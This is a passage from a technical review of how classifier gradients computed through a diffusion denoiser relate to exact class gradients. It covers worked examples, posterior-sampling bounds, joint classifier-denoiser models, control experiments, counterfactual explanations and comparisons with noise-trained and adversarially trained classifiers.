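Here the chain applies the correct filter, J, to the wrong vector. It uses the classifier's gradient at the mean, ∇c(x̂), whereas the exact formula uses the average gradient over all plausible clean images. If the classifier's gradient changes erratically between similar images, averaging would cancel much of the erratic part. The chain doesn't average, so only J can remove it.

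With other posteriors, the exact gradient need not resemble J times a classifier gradient. Suppose c is a step function that equals 0 on one side of a boundary and 1 on the other. Its gradient is zero away from the boundary, so the chain's gradient is almost always zero. But the exact gradient is generally nonzero as long as the plausible clean images fall on both sides of the boundary.

### A two-point example

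The smallest case that shows all this has one pixel and two equally likely clean images, x0 = −1 and x0 = +1. Dytso and colleagues use the same distribution as a test case. The denoised value is tanh(x/σ²). When σ² = 1, x̂ = tanh(x) and the posterior variance is 1 − tanh²(x).

Let the target class contain x0 = +1 but not x0 = −1. A denoiser conditioned on this class returns 1, so the exact gradient of the class's log probability is 1 − tanh(x).

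For the classifier, take c(x0) = 1/(1 + e^(−k·x0)), a sigmoid with steepness k. The gradient of the chain's log probability is

k (1 − tanh²(x)) (1 − c(tanh(x))).

The table compares this with the exact answer for k = 2 and k = 10. The "averaged" columns give the gradient of log E[c(x0) | x], which uses the same classifier but averages its outputs over the two clean images.

| x | Exact | Chain, k = 2 | Averaged, k = 2 | Chain, k = 10 | Averaged, k = 10 |
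|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.905 | 0.311 | 0.443 | 1.81 | 1.903 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.762 | 5 | 1.000 |
| 1.5 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |

The k = 10 classifier gives each of the two clean images its correct label with probability 99.995%, and averaging its outputs reproduces the exact gradient to within about 0.1%. Almost all of the chain's error at k = 10 must therefore come from evaluating the classifier at tanh(x), a value that no clean image has. The chain's gradient is five times too large at x = 0 and more than 400 times too small at x = 1.5. It is nearly right at x = −1.5 only by coincidence, since k = 50 would give 9.0 there.

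At k = 2, some of the error comes from the classifier, which gives the clean image −1 a 12% chance of belonging to class +1. As a result, even the averaged version is far off at x = −1.5. The chain's exact match at x = 0 is another coincidence, because its gradient there is always k/2.

If we replace the sigmoid with the straight line c(x0) = (1 + x0)/2, the chain's output becomes (1 + tanh(x))/2. This is the true class probability, so the gradient is exact at every x. On the two clean images, this classifier outputs 0 and 1, as a sigmoid does in the limit of very large k. Two classifiers can agree on every clean image and still give very different chain gradients, because the chain also depends on their outputs between the clean images. Training on clean images does not determine these outputs. In practice, classifiers tend to be overconfident, so they are closer to the steep sigmoid than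 to the line.

With a single pixel, the chain can only get the size of the gradient wrong. The sign is correct in every row of the table. Images have many pixels, so the relative sizes of the gradient's components also matter.

### Bounding the Jensen gap

Chung et al. proved a bound on the gap for diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), the successor to the previous section's manifold-constraint method for reconstructing images. DPS uses the likelihood of the measurement given the clean image in place of c(x0) and, like the chain, evaluates that likelihood at x̂.

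The bound rests on a simple fact. If a function f changes by at most L per unit of distance, each plausible clean image contributes an error of at most L times its distance from x̂. Averaging gives

|E[f(x0) | x] − f(x̂)| ≤ L · E[‖x0 − x̂‖ | x].

For DPS, f is a Gaussian density, and L combines the maximum slope of that density with the largest derivative of the measurement process. The gap is therefore small if the likelihood is nearly flat or the plausible clean images are close together.

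The bound is loose for three reasons. L is the steepest slope anywhere, including in regions that contain no plausible images. The distance adds up variation over all the pixels, most of which may be irrelevant to the measurement or the class. The proof also discards signs, so the bound doesn't account for errors in opposite directions cancelling. For an affine function these errors cancel completely, so the gap is zero, but the bound is still positive.

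A more serious limitation is that the bound applies to the likelihood and not its gradient. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) make this criticism in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, and add that the bound comes with no explanation of when it is small. The two-point example shows both problems at x = 0 with k = 10. The sigmoid's steepest slope is k/4 = 2.5 and both clean images are at distance 1, so the bound is 2.5, even though two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Both probabilities are 0.5 by symmetry, so the actual gap is zero, but the gradient is still wrong by a factor of five.

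### What the missing spread does

DPS in effect replaces the posterior with a single point at its mean. In the two-variance example from the previous section, σ² = 1 and the posterior variances are 0.8 and 0.0099. Suppose we measure both coordinates with noise variance 0.1, and each measurement is 1 higher than the denoised value. To compute the DPS gradient, we divide each difference by 0.1 and multiply by J, which gives (8, 0.099). For the exact gradient, we divide by 0.1 plus the coordinate's posterior variance before multiplying by J, because uncertainty about x0 adds to the measurement noise. This gives (0.89, 0.090).

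The DPS gradient is nine times as large as the exact gradient along the data direction but only 10% larger across it, because a sharply tuned likelihood exaggerates the directions in which the clean image is most uncertain. In this example, the DPS gradient is 0.7° from the data direction, closer than the exact gradient at 5.8°. Closeness to the data manifold is therefore poor evidence that a gradient is accurate.

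Burns and Fridovich-Keil explain that, in practice, DPS usually scales its gradient by a hand-tuned constant divided by the current mismatch, instead of by the measurement-noise factor from its derivation. They found that, depending on the constant, the measurement gets too much or too little weight relative to the image prior at intermediate steps.

To separate this error from errors in a learned score, they tested samplers on small synthetic distributions whose unconditional score is known exactly. They also replaced the prior with a finite set of N clean examples. They weighted each example by how likely it is to have produced the noisy input, and the weighted average of the examples' likelihoods is the exact likelihood. The same method would work for a classifier, with Σ wᵢ c(x0ᵢ) in place of c(x̂).

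The approximate samplers still failed. Some produced outputs that were plausible under the prior but inconsistent with the measurement, and DPS could also produce outputs that fit the measurement but were implausible under the prior. These failures occurred even with linear measurements, Gaussian noise and only one correct answer, as long as the prior had several separate peaks. Natural images of different classes presumably form such a prior, so these results give reason to doubt the chain, although the experiments did not involve image classifiers.

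### Can the chain be corrected?

One correction adds the posterior covariance back, as in the two-variance calculation. It is exact for Gaussian data. However, it has a closed form only if the measurement is affine and its noise is Gaussian, so it has none for a neural classifier.

Another option is to average the classifier's outputs over points sampled from a Gaussian centred on x̂. Shen and colleagues argue that this fails for images, because in high dimensions nearly all samples from a Gaussian lie on a thin shell around its centre, and real images are unlikely to be on that shell. The samples look like blurry images covered in static, while the exact formula requires averaging over sharp, plausible photographs.

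One can get such photographs by running the full reverse diffusion process from the noisy image many times. Classifying each result and computing the covariance between the classifier's output and the pixels would estimate the exact gradient, without differentiating either network. But each sample needs a separate multi-step run, which Burns and Fridovich-Keil consider too much computation to do inside a sampler.

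A fast correction that always works is unlikely to exist. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) proves a lower bound implying that methods like DPS must, in general, either sample from the wrong distribution or take prohibitively long. This is a worst-case result, so good approximations may still exist for particular images and classifiers.

Shen and colleagues defend the uncorrected gradient on different grounds. They argue that, whatever its relation to p(y | x), small steps along it should lower the chain's own loss. They prove that one step reduces the loss by at least a fixed fraction, assuming that the loss and the score are sufficiently smooth and that the loss has no bad stationary points. That fraction is proportional to the square of the posterior covariance's smallest eigenvalue, which is close to zero for images near a data manifold. The guaranteed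 reduction is then tiny, though the actual reduction may be much larger. Lowering the chain's loss also doesn't necessarily make the image look more like the class.

### Using the score difference directly

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) took class gradients from a diffusion model without using a classifier. They wanted to know whether training a classifier to have perceptually aligned gradients makes it robust to adversarial examples. Taking those gradients from a classifier that was already robust would have made the argument circular, so they needed another source.

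For CIFAR-10 they trained a diffusion model with eleven labels, one for each of the ten classes and one meaning that no class was given. The same network then provides both the class-conditional and the unconditional score, which avoids having to match the scales of two models. For every training image and every class, they subtracted the unconditional score from the class-conditional one and stored the result as a target. They then trained an ordinary classifier on clean images with the loss

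cross-entropy + λ Σ_y (1 − cosine similarity between the gradient for class y and its target),

where λ sets the weight of the second term, and the gradient is that of the network's raw output for the class. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so the length of the target has no effect.

The score difference is the class gradient at a noisy image, but the classifier is given clean ones. Ganz and colleagues therefore assumed that log p(y | x0) is approximately log p(y | x) at the noise level they used. They chose an intermediate level because, they report, too little noise makes the two scores almost identical and their difference look meaningless, while too much makes the difference unrelated to the input image.

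The formula for the exact class gradient explains both failures. At low noise, the noisy image almost determines the clean one, so conditioning on the label barely changes the denoised image. Dividing by a small σ² would restore the size of this difference if the scores were exact, but with trained networks the errors in the two estimates are probably larger than the difference. At high noise, the posterior over clean images approaches the distribution of the whole dataset, and E[x0 | x, y] − E[x0 | x] approaches the average image of the class minus the average image of the dataset, which is the same for every input. At medium noise, the difference is large enough to estimate and still depends on the image.

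A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 55.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, when the attacker could change the image by an L2 distance of up to 0.5. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 fell to 0%. This training also lowered clean accuracy from 93.6% to 78.6%. Adversarial training did better on both measures, with 60.8% under attack and 86.8% on clean images. For a vision transformer trained from scratch, however, the score-based targets beat adversarial training on both.

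Ganz and colleagues also tried a crude target, the average image of the class minus the input image. With it, the ResNet-18 reached 47.3% under the same attack. This target resembles the high-noise limit, so much of the robustness seems to come from pointing very roughly towards the class, and the more specific information in the score difference adds about eight percentage points. Viewed as images, the crude targets have ghostly outlines from the subtraction, while the score differences concentrate on the object and show features of the target class, such as those of a horse.

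So a reasonable estimate of the exact class gradient can be perceptually aligned without an off-the-shelf classifier. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the chain's gradients look like images partly because they resemble the exact ones. The chain could also produce image-like gradients that are wrong.

### One function for both tasks

The classifier and the denoiser in the chain are trained separately, so the classifier's gradient is not constrained to correspond to a difference of denoisers. Thiry and Guth avoid this problem by training a single network to represent log p(x, y), the joint log density of noisy images and labels.

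The network computes a list of features f(x). A linear layer followed by a softmax turns these into the class probabilities p(y | x), as in an ordinary classifier. The log density of the image itself is a quadratic function of the same features:

log p(x) = −½ (w·f(x))² − log Z,

where w is a learned vector and Z is a normalising constant. Adding log p(y | x) gives the joint log density. One forward pass therefore classifies the image. Backpropagating log p(x) to the pixels gives the score, and Tweedie's formula turns the score into a denoised image. Backpropagating log p(x, y) gives the class-conditional denoiser in the same way. Z is hard to compute but depends only on the network's weights, so it vanishes from all these gradients.

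Since log p(y | x) = log p(x, y) − log p(x), the gradient of this classifier is the difference between its two denoisers, divided by σ². The Jacobian of the unconditional denoiser is exactly symmetric because the score is the gradient of a scalar function. For one noisy CIFAR-10 image, the Jacobian's three largest eigenvalues were between 2.0 and 2.7, and their eigenvectors showed large-scale features of the image. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues looked like unstructured noise. One of those eigenvalues was −0.000019, so even this Jacobian was not quite a covariance matrix.

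A standard classifier architecture is poorly suited to this. Thiry and Guth cite earlier work that got poor results using the gradient of such a network as a denoiser. They made the activation functions of a ResNet-18 smooth, removed the additive constants and many of the normalisation layers, and added connections that imitate those in denoising networks. The training loss is the sum of the usual classification loss on noisy images and the squared error of the score.

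On CIFAR-10, the joint network classified 96.3% of test images correctly, compared with 96.5% for a standard ResNet-18, and it denoised only slightly worse than dedicated denoisers. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 69.8%. It was more robust to adversarial attacks than the standard classifier, but less robust than JEM, an earlier joint model. JEM took 36 hours to train on CIFAR-10, while the joint network took 1.3 hours.

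The difference formula holds exactly for the network's own probabilities, but those may be wrong. Thiry and Guth also used natural images for the denoising part of the loss, but for the classification part they blended and spliced training images, which improves accuracy and produces unnatural pictures. They acknowledge that using different images for the two parts contradicts the assumption of a single joint distribution.

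The noise levels also differed, with σ up to 20 for classification and 100 for denoising, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. In an example at σ = 50, the difference between the conditional and unconditional denoised images had to be magnified 500 times to be visible. Thiry and Guth conclude that the label was not very informative at that noise level. Another possible reason is that the network had never learned to classify images that noisy. In preliminary experiments, the joint network also generated worse images than standard diffusion models, so its scores, and therefore its class gradients, are probably less accurate over the full range of noise.

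## Do the gradients look like images, and is that the classifier's doing or the denoiser's?

The gradients in the published pictures look at least roughly like images. But there are few such pictures, none comes from an unmodified classifier, and the denoiser probably produces most of the structure people see in them. The classifier also contributes, but a picture of a single gradient cannot show how much.

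### The pictures in DiffAug

The main figure in *DiffAug* shows an ImageNet photograph next to the chain's gradient. Sastry and colleagues added noise up to timestep 300 on a schedule that runs to 999. If their diffusion model used the usual linear schedule, timestep 300 corresponds to σ ≈ 1.2 on the model's pixel scale, or about 0.6 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is a lot of noise, but they report that denoised images from timesteps below 350 stay fairly close to the original.

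The classifier in this picture is a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Sastry and colleagues took a checkpoint trained for 800 epochs and fine-tuned it for another 20, with half of the loss coming from denoised images at random noise levels. The network was therefore trained on the kind of blurry images that a one-shot denoiser produces. The gradient of an off-the-shelf classifier, which lacks this training, may well be noisier at a denoised image.

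The paper's other gradient pictures come from classifiers trained to guide a diffusion model. Some of these take only the noisy image, while the "denoising-augmented" ones take both the noisy image and its denoised version. So no picture in the paper shows gradients from a classifier trained only on clean images, which is the case people usually have in mind. For that case, the paper gives only a theoretical argument.

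One figure does isolate the effect of the denoiser Jacobian J. The denoising-augmented classifier depends on the noisy image x both directly and through the denoised image x̂, so its gradient has two parts:

d log p/dx = ∂ log p/∂x + Jᵀ ∂ log p/∂x̂.

Sastry and colleagues plot the total derivative, both partial derivatives, and one of those partials, ∂ log p/∂x̂, after multiplication by Jᵀ. The plots of ∂ log p/∂x̂ before and after multiplication use the same network, image and label, so only J can account for the difference between them. This is a sensible test of their claim that J introduces the alignment. But if the alignment appears only after multiplication, the plot of the product is weak evidence that the classifier itself uses meaningful features.

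Their decomposition of J for CIFAR-10 images involves no classifier. They plot the patterns and give the singular value of each one (the factor by which J scales it), averaged over the images. The table lists some of these values, counting components from 0.

| Component | 0 | 10 | 35 | 75 | 130 | 200 | 285 | 500 | 935 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 2.40 | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

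The matrix J has 3,072 components. It amplifies a few patterns, passes a couple of hundred more at reduced strength, and nearly removes the rest.

All this evidence is visual. *DiffAug* contains no numerical measure of alignment and no blind human ratings of the gradients. The singular values describe the denoiser and do not measure how recognisable a gradient is.

### What happens to a random vector

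We can use the singular values to consider what Jᵀv would look like if we replaced the classifier's gradient g with a vector v of independent standard normal noise, which carries no information about the image or the label.

The component of Jᵀv along the k-th pattern is the singular value s_k times a standard normal random number, so the expected squared length of Jᵀv is Σ s_k². Interpolating between the published values gives a sum of about 90, compared with 3,072 for v. Multiplying by Jᵀ therefore removes about 97% of the squared length, but the loss isn't visible once the result is rescaled for display. About 80% of the remaining squared length is in the first 75 patterns and about 97% is in the first 200, which contained only 6.5% of the squared length of v.

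So multiplying a random vector v by J once, without any classifier, moves nearly all of it into the patterns that Sastry and colleagues judged perceptually aligned. If the denoiser is exact and the posterior is Gaussian, multiplying v by σ√J would give a typical difference between a plausible clean image and the denoised average. Multiplying by J itself favours the leading patterns even more.

A reasonable guess is that Jᵀv would look like a blotchy texture that follows the outlines in the image, rather than like a nose or a wheel. The first ten patterns hold only about a third of its squared length, and their signs and sizes are random. The guess about outlines comes from face denoisers, where Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the leading patterns follow the contours of the face.

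The closest published experiment is probably Manor and Michaeli's, which produced changes to facial features from random vectors, without a classifier. However, they multiplied by J many times, which amplifies the leading patterns far more than a single multiplication does. In *DiffAug*'s numbers, one multiplication strengthens component 0 relative to component 75 by a factor of 4.7. Ten multiplications, the number Graikos and colleagues use, would strengthen it by a factor of about five million.

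*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) makes a different random-direction comparison, by moving a diffusion model's internal features along various directions. The principal directions changed things like pose and gender, whereas random directions of the same size changed the image only slightly. This fits with a Jacobian that shrinks most of a random vector, but the experiment was in feature space instead of pixel space. It also kept the scale fixed, whereas gradient pictures are rescaled until whatever is left becomes visible.

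The random-vector argument still allows the classifier to influence the gradient. In the earlier two-variance example, filtering turned the gradient (1, 5) into (0.8, 0.05), and it would turn (−1, 5) into (−0.8, 0.05). Both results lie close to the line along which the data vary, but they point in opposite directions. If the first coordinate were the width of a smile, following the first gradient would widen the smile and following the second would narrow it.

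A gradient described as "aligned" can show features of the input image, such as the outline of a dog, or features of the target class, such as fins when the target is "goldfish". J is the same for every label, so it can produce the dog's outline on its own, but anything specific to the target class has to come from g.

### Controls that would separate the two

This problem has come up before with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most for a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, gave similar-looking maps even after much of the network had been randomized. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector,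 which people readily mistake for an explanation because the edges belong to the object. Plain gradients did respond to the changes. The worry here is that J could turn a plain gradient, which passes these tests, into something closer to an edge detector.

The most direct control replaces the classifier's gradient with a random vector v. The experimenter computes Jᵀv for several draws of v, applies the same rescaling and contrast enhancement as for the real gradient, and asks people to pick out the real one. If they can't, the picture contains no visible evidence about the classifier. Each vector requires only one backward pass through the denoiser.

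A classifier with random weights is a somewhat harder baseline to beat, because its gradient isn't white noise. Convolutions and image patches make neighbouring pixels vary together even before training. Comparing this gradient with the random vector shows the effect of the architecture, and comparing it with the trained classifier's gradient shows the effect of training. A classifier trained on shuffled labels is a stricter baseline still, because it has learned to use image features, but those features have nothing to do with the true classes.

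Wrong labels test whether the visible structure depends on the class. One keeps the image, the noise and both networks, and changes only the label. There is a trap here, though. Class probabilities add up to one, so

Σ_y p(y) ∇ log p(y) = 0.

With two classes, the two gradients therefore point in opposite directions, and their pictures are photographic negatives of each other. With many classes, the gradients for unlikely labels share a large term that lowers the score of the most likely class, so their pictures may look alike even if the classifier has learned different features for each label. It is better to run this test on the network's raw outputs, before the softmax.

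One can also keep the classifier and swap the denoiser. Graikos and colleagues found that the leading components of better image generators show more and sharper variation, and that strengthening class conditioning with classifier-free guidance widens the gap between generators. If the same classifier's gradient looks sharper with a better diffusion model, we should attribute the difference to the diffusion model. The swap also changes the denoised image slightly, so a careful experiment would evaluate g at one fixed point and multiply it by each denoiser's Jacobian.

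One number that could supplement the pictures is gᵀJg/‖g‖², divided by its average for random vectors. For an exact denoiser, gᵀJg is the variance of g·x0 over the plausible clean images, divided by σ². The ratio therefore compares how much the classifier's linearised output varies across those images with how much a random linear function of the same norm does. A value well above 1 would mean that the classifier's gradient g already leans towards realistic changes before the denoiser filters it.

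The other number is the cosine similarity between Jᵀg and an estimate of the exact class gradient, which can come from a class-conditional diffusion model as in the previous section. This would measure agreement with the class instead of with images in general, but it has to be compared with the similarity expected by chance. Two random vectors with 3,072 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. After both pass through a filter with *DiffAug*'s singular values, the typical figure rises to roughly 0.15, because the filter mostly confines them to the same, much smaller subspace. A cosine of 0.15 between two filtered gradients could therefore be pure chance.

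Sastry and colleagues report none of these controls. Their before-and-after comparison shows that J adds structure to one real gradient, but not how much it would add to an uninformative one. The singular values can't replace that test, but they suggest that random vectors would reproduce much of the image-like texture but none of the dependence on the label.

### Counterfactual explanations

The question has practical consequences for counterfactual explanations. These change an image until the classifier's decision changes, and then present the difference as an explanation. For example, if a face classifier switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" after the mouth widens, the mouth presumably matters to it. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, write the usual objective as

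minimise r(x*, x) + λ ℓ(f(x), y′),

where x* is the original image, r measures the distance from it, and ℓ is the classifier f's loss for the desired class y′. An adversarial attack solves the same problem. With an ordinary classifier and a simple pixel distance, the solution is usually a faint pattern of static that flips the decision and explains nothing to a human.

Diffusion models can help by pulling the image back towards realistic photographs while the classifier's gradient pushes it towards the new class. But two or more networks have then shaped the result, so it is no longer obvious which one the explanation describes.

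Augustin and colleagues (2022) added a third network, a robust classifier. According to *DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025), the method combines this classifier's gradient with the ordinary classifier's through a cone projection, to avoid adversarial examples. The projection moves the robust classifier's gradient just far enough to lie within a fixed angle of the ordinary classifier's gradient. If that angle is below 90°, a small step in the resulting direction still raises the ordinary classifier's log probability.

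Suppose the angle is 30° and the two gradients start out perpendicular, since unrelated directions in high dimensions nearly are. The result has a component of cos 30° ≈ 0.87 along the ordinary gradient and sin 30° = 0.5 along the robust one, for a total length of 1. The robust classifier contributes only a quarter of the squared length, but if the ordinary gradient looks like static, that quarter may contain nearly everything a person can recognise. The final image changes the ordinary classifier's decision, but its visible features may come mostly from the robust classifier's gradient.

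*DocVCE* explains classifiers of scanned documents using a diffusion model that works on compressed images, and it backpropagates through the one-shot denoised estimate. Even so, Saifullah and colleagues write that direct classifier guidance generally produces adversarial examples, and they saw this in their preliminary experiments. So backpropagating through a denoiser doesn't reliably make the gradient meaningful, at least for this kind of model.

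Their remedy, taken from Farid and colleagues, compares the classifier's gradient with the difference between the diffusion model's conditional and unconditional scores. They set the classifier's gradient to zero in any patch of the image where the angle between the two is too large. This is a sensible way to get clean pictures, but if the classifier relies on a feature that the diffusion model does not associate with the class, the filter may delete the very feature a user needs to know about.

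*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) leaves J out and rescales the classifier's gradient at the estimated clean image. It lets only the pixels with the largest gradients change, typically the top 5% or 10%, and the diffusion model fills in the new content. The classifier therefore largely determines where the image changes, while the diffusion model largely determines what the change looks like.

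Guo and colleagues say that counterfactual explanations uncover the causal factors behind a model's decisions. This is right in a narrow sense, because if swapping one image for another flips the decision, the difference between the images caused the flip. But that difference can include several changes. Cheeks and eyes change with the mouth in photographs of smiling people, so a diffusion model will tend to change all of them, even if the classifier only responds to the mouth. *DocVCE* partly addresses this with a second stage that restores regions of the original image that are unimportant for the new label. Restoring parts of the image and rechecking the decision is a better test of what the classifier uses than the realism of the full counterfactual.

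These images can still be useful for studying classifiers. *DiG IN* (2024), which uses diffusion models to look for classifier failures, gives the example of ImageNet classifiers that label graffiti as "freight car" because graffiti often appears on the freight cars in the training images. Suppose we use such a classifier to guide an unconditional diffusion model towards "freight car", and the result is a bare wall with graffiti on it. The diffusion model has no labels, so the association between graffiti and "freight car" must come from the classifier. This inference is weaker with a conditional diffusion model, which may have learned the same association from the same training images.

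*DiG IN* also points out that the search can only find failures that the diffusion model can generate. The denoiser therefore limits which images can appear in an explanation, and the classifier only affects which of those images the search finds.

### Does the filter only remove unreal changes?

A good defence of the denoiser's role is that, ideally, J removes only the parts of the gradient that correspond to changes no real image undergoes. If we want to know how a classifier treats real photographs, removing its response to impossible ones makes the explanation more accurate. The previous section supports this up to a point, since the exact class gradient also has no component in directions along which the plausible clean images do not vary.

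But actual denoisers don't cleanly separate real directions from unreal ones. *DiffAug*'s singular values fall smoothly from 2.40 to 0.01. The pattern at position 200 keeps 17% of its strength and the one at position 0 gains 140%, although both may describe changes that real images undergo. The denoiser probably weakens fine texture most, and a classifier may well depend on it. So the denoiser also changes the relative importance of realistic features, and a user who sees only the filtered gradient could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies mainly on broad shapes.

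Realistic changes can also be adversarial. Zaher and colleagues cite several studies that found adversarial examples on the data manifold, some made with generative models. They therefore reject the view, which they trace to Wachter and colleagues (2017), that adversarial examples, unlike explanations, lie outside the set of possible images. Even a perfect projection onto the manifold would not remove the adversarial examples found on it.

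Zaher and colleagues' own method searches for a path between images made by a generator, and measures the path's length using the internal features of robust networks. This discourages changes that are brittle by those networks' measure. The researchers say they want to explain standard classifiers, not robust ones. Yet the robust networks' features determine which changes count as small, so the method may avoid brittle features that the standard classifier relies on.

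Unrealistic directions can reasonably be ignored when explaining why a classifier labels clean photographs correctly, but removing them from the gradient is a flaw if the goal is to explain why it fails under attack or on images from a faulty camera, since the removed part may be the whole explanation.

### Do robustness and alignment occur together?

Classifying denoised images makes the predictions more robust and also gives aligned gradients, so Sastry and colleagues present the chain as further evidence that the two properties occur together. They connect it to *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), an early version of the paper by Ganz and colleagues.

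Ganz and colleagues trained a single classifier to have aligned gradients, then attacked it with no denoiser in front. Their results are quite different evidence from results on a denoised classifier, where the denoiser can produce both the aligned gradients and the robustness without any change to the classifier.

A rough calculation shows how. Let m be the classifier's margin, meaning the log probability of its preferred class minus that of the runner-up, and let g_m be the gradient of m at the denoised image. A small change δ to the noisy image changes the margin by about (Jᵀg_m)·δ, so the smallest change that flips the decision has a length of about

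m/‖Jᵀg_m‖.

In the two-variance example with g_m = (1, 5), multiplying by J shortens the gradient enough to increase the distance to the decision boundary by a factor of about 6.4. It also turns the gradient almost onto the data direction. Because J produces both the greater robustness and the better alignment, finding the two together is little evidence that either causes the other.

Certified robustness and aligned gradients can also each occur without the other. Randomized smoothing only counts labels, so rounding the classifier's output to a hard label would leave every certificate unchanged. The chain's gradient would then be zero almost everywhere, so the system would have certified robustness without an aligned gradient at any individual noisy image.

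*DiffAug*'s accuracy figures suggest that the reverse can happen for some kinds of robustness. Sastry and colleagues tested classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with corruptions such as blur, fog and noise, by averaging predictions over denoised copies at several noise levels. At the highest severity, this raised the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 17.9% to 27.1% but lowered that of an ordinary vision transformer from 50.8% to 48.3%. The same type of filter acts on both classifiers' gradients, so the theory predicts image-like structure in both, yet only the ResNet-50 became more robust. The paper doesn't show gradients for either classifier, so the image-like structure remains a prediction.

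Sastry and colleagues also extend the claim to DDA, a method that denoises in many steps. But their theorem and pictures cover only a single pass, so they have not really shown alignment for DDA.

A more informative experiment would hold the denoiser fixed and vary the classifier. Sastry and colleagues already have a suitable pair of classifiers, a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning on denoised images. With the same denoiser, fine-tuning raised certified accuracy from 36.3% to 40.3% at radius 0.5, and from 25.5% to 32.5% at radius 1. If robustness and alignment are correlated in the classifier itself, the fine-tuned transformer should have the better-aligned gradient, measured against random vectors passed through the same J. *DiffAug* shows only the fine-tuned transformer's gradient, so the comparison is still missing.

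## How do they compare with the gradients of noise-trained and adversarially trained classifiers?

Noise-trained and adversarially trained classifiers can have image-like gradients without a denoiser. In a small test, a noise-trained classifier steered a diffusion model much better than an ordinary classifier behind a denoiser, but smoothing the gradients through the denoiser and classifier over the sampling steps removed most of the difference. There seems to be no similar comparison with adversarially trained classifiers.

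Papers in this literature use "robust" to mean different things. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) calls a noise-trained classifier "robust". *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) calls the same kind of classifier "vanilla" and keeps "robust" for one trained on noise and adversarial attacks together.

### Three mechanisms

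A noise-trained classifier learns the class probabilities of noisy images directly. If it gives a noisy image x the probabilities q(y | x), its loss at x, averaged over the possible labels, is −Σ_y p(y | x) log q(y | x), which is smallest when q equals the true probability p. Gaussian noise can move an image anywhere, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing the loss makes q equal p at every x, and the gradient of log q is then the exact class gradient. Training on clean images determines q only at clean images.

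Training only gets close to this ideal, and a low loss doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. Adding a very fine ripple to q barely changes the loss but can create steep slopes everywhere. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* that this can't happen if the estimated densities stay smooth enough as they converge to the true one, because the gradients of their logarithms then converge too.

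Adversarial training replaces each training image with a nearby one that the network classifies badly, ideally the worst within a fixed distance ε. For small ε, the loss at that image is roughly the ordinary loss plus ε times the length of the loss gradient. Adversarial training therefore penalises sensitivity to small changes in every direction equally and uses no model of which images are likely. Diffusion denoising leaves the classifier unchanged and filters its gradient with the denoiser Jacobian J.

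*GradCheck* describes noise training as a special type of adversarial training, but the comparison is loose. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28, though its component along any one direction is typically only 0.5. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into the most damaging direction. So noise training at σ should protect against attacks of length roughly σ, but not against attacks as long as the noise.

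### A case where they agree

For a linear model the mechanisms turn out to be almost the same. Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C, and we want to predict a number y = a·x0 plus some label noise. A linear model w·x trained on clean data learns w = a. If we train it on noisy data, the expected squared error is

E[(w·(x0 + σε) − y)²] = E[(w·x0 − y)²] + σ²‖w‖²,

where ε is standard normal noise. The minimum is at

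w = (C + σ²I)⁻¹ C a.

For Gaussian data, the denoiser Jacobian is J = (C + σ²I)⁻¹C, so the noise-trained weights are exactly Ja. Denoising the input and then applying the clean-trained model gives the same gradient. In the earlier two-variance example, where C = diag(4, 0.01), σ² = 1 and a = (1, 5), both methods give the gradient (0.8, 0.05).

Now we replace the noise with an attack of length up to ε. If the model's error on an example is r, the attack can raise the squared error to at most (|r| + ε‖w‖)². With Gaussian data and Gaussian label noise, the best weights again have the form (C + λI)⁻¹Ca, but λ now depends on ε and on the typical size of the errors. The penalty treats both coordinates alike, but it mostly removes the second one, because that coordinate varies so little that removing its weight hardly increases the error.

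The mechanisms differ for neural networks, which are not linear. Unlike the chain, a noise-trained classifier can learn the average of the class probabilities over the plausible clean images, so it has no Jensen gap. Adversarial training does not aim at p(y | x) for any noise level, so although the resulting classifier's gradient may point in a sensible direction, there is no reason to expect it to have the same length as the exact class gradient.

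### Sensitivity along and across the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, extend this idea to neural networks. They propose that gradients are perceptually aligned when a classifier is less sensitive to changes that leave the data manifold than to changes along it, a property they call off-manifold robustness. Let f be the classifier's output for one class and P the projection onto the tangent directions at an image. The share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold is

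‖∇f − P∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖².

They prove that, in the limit of very small Gaussian noise u, this share equals

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²],

where u_off is the part of the noise that points off the manifold. The proof uses the fact that small noise changes f by about ∇f·u, which has a mean square of σ²‖∇f‖². In the two-variance example, if we treat the first coordinate as the manifold, the share is 96% for the gradient (1, 5) and 0.4% for (0.8, 0.05).

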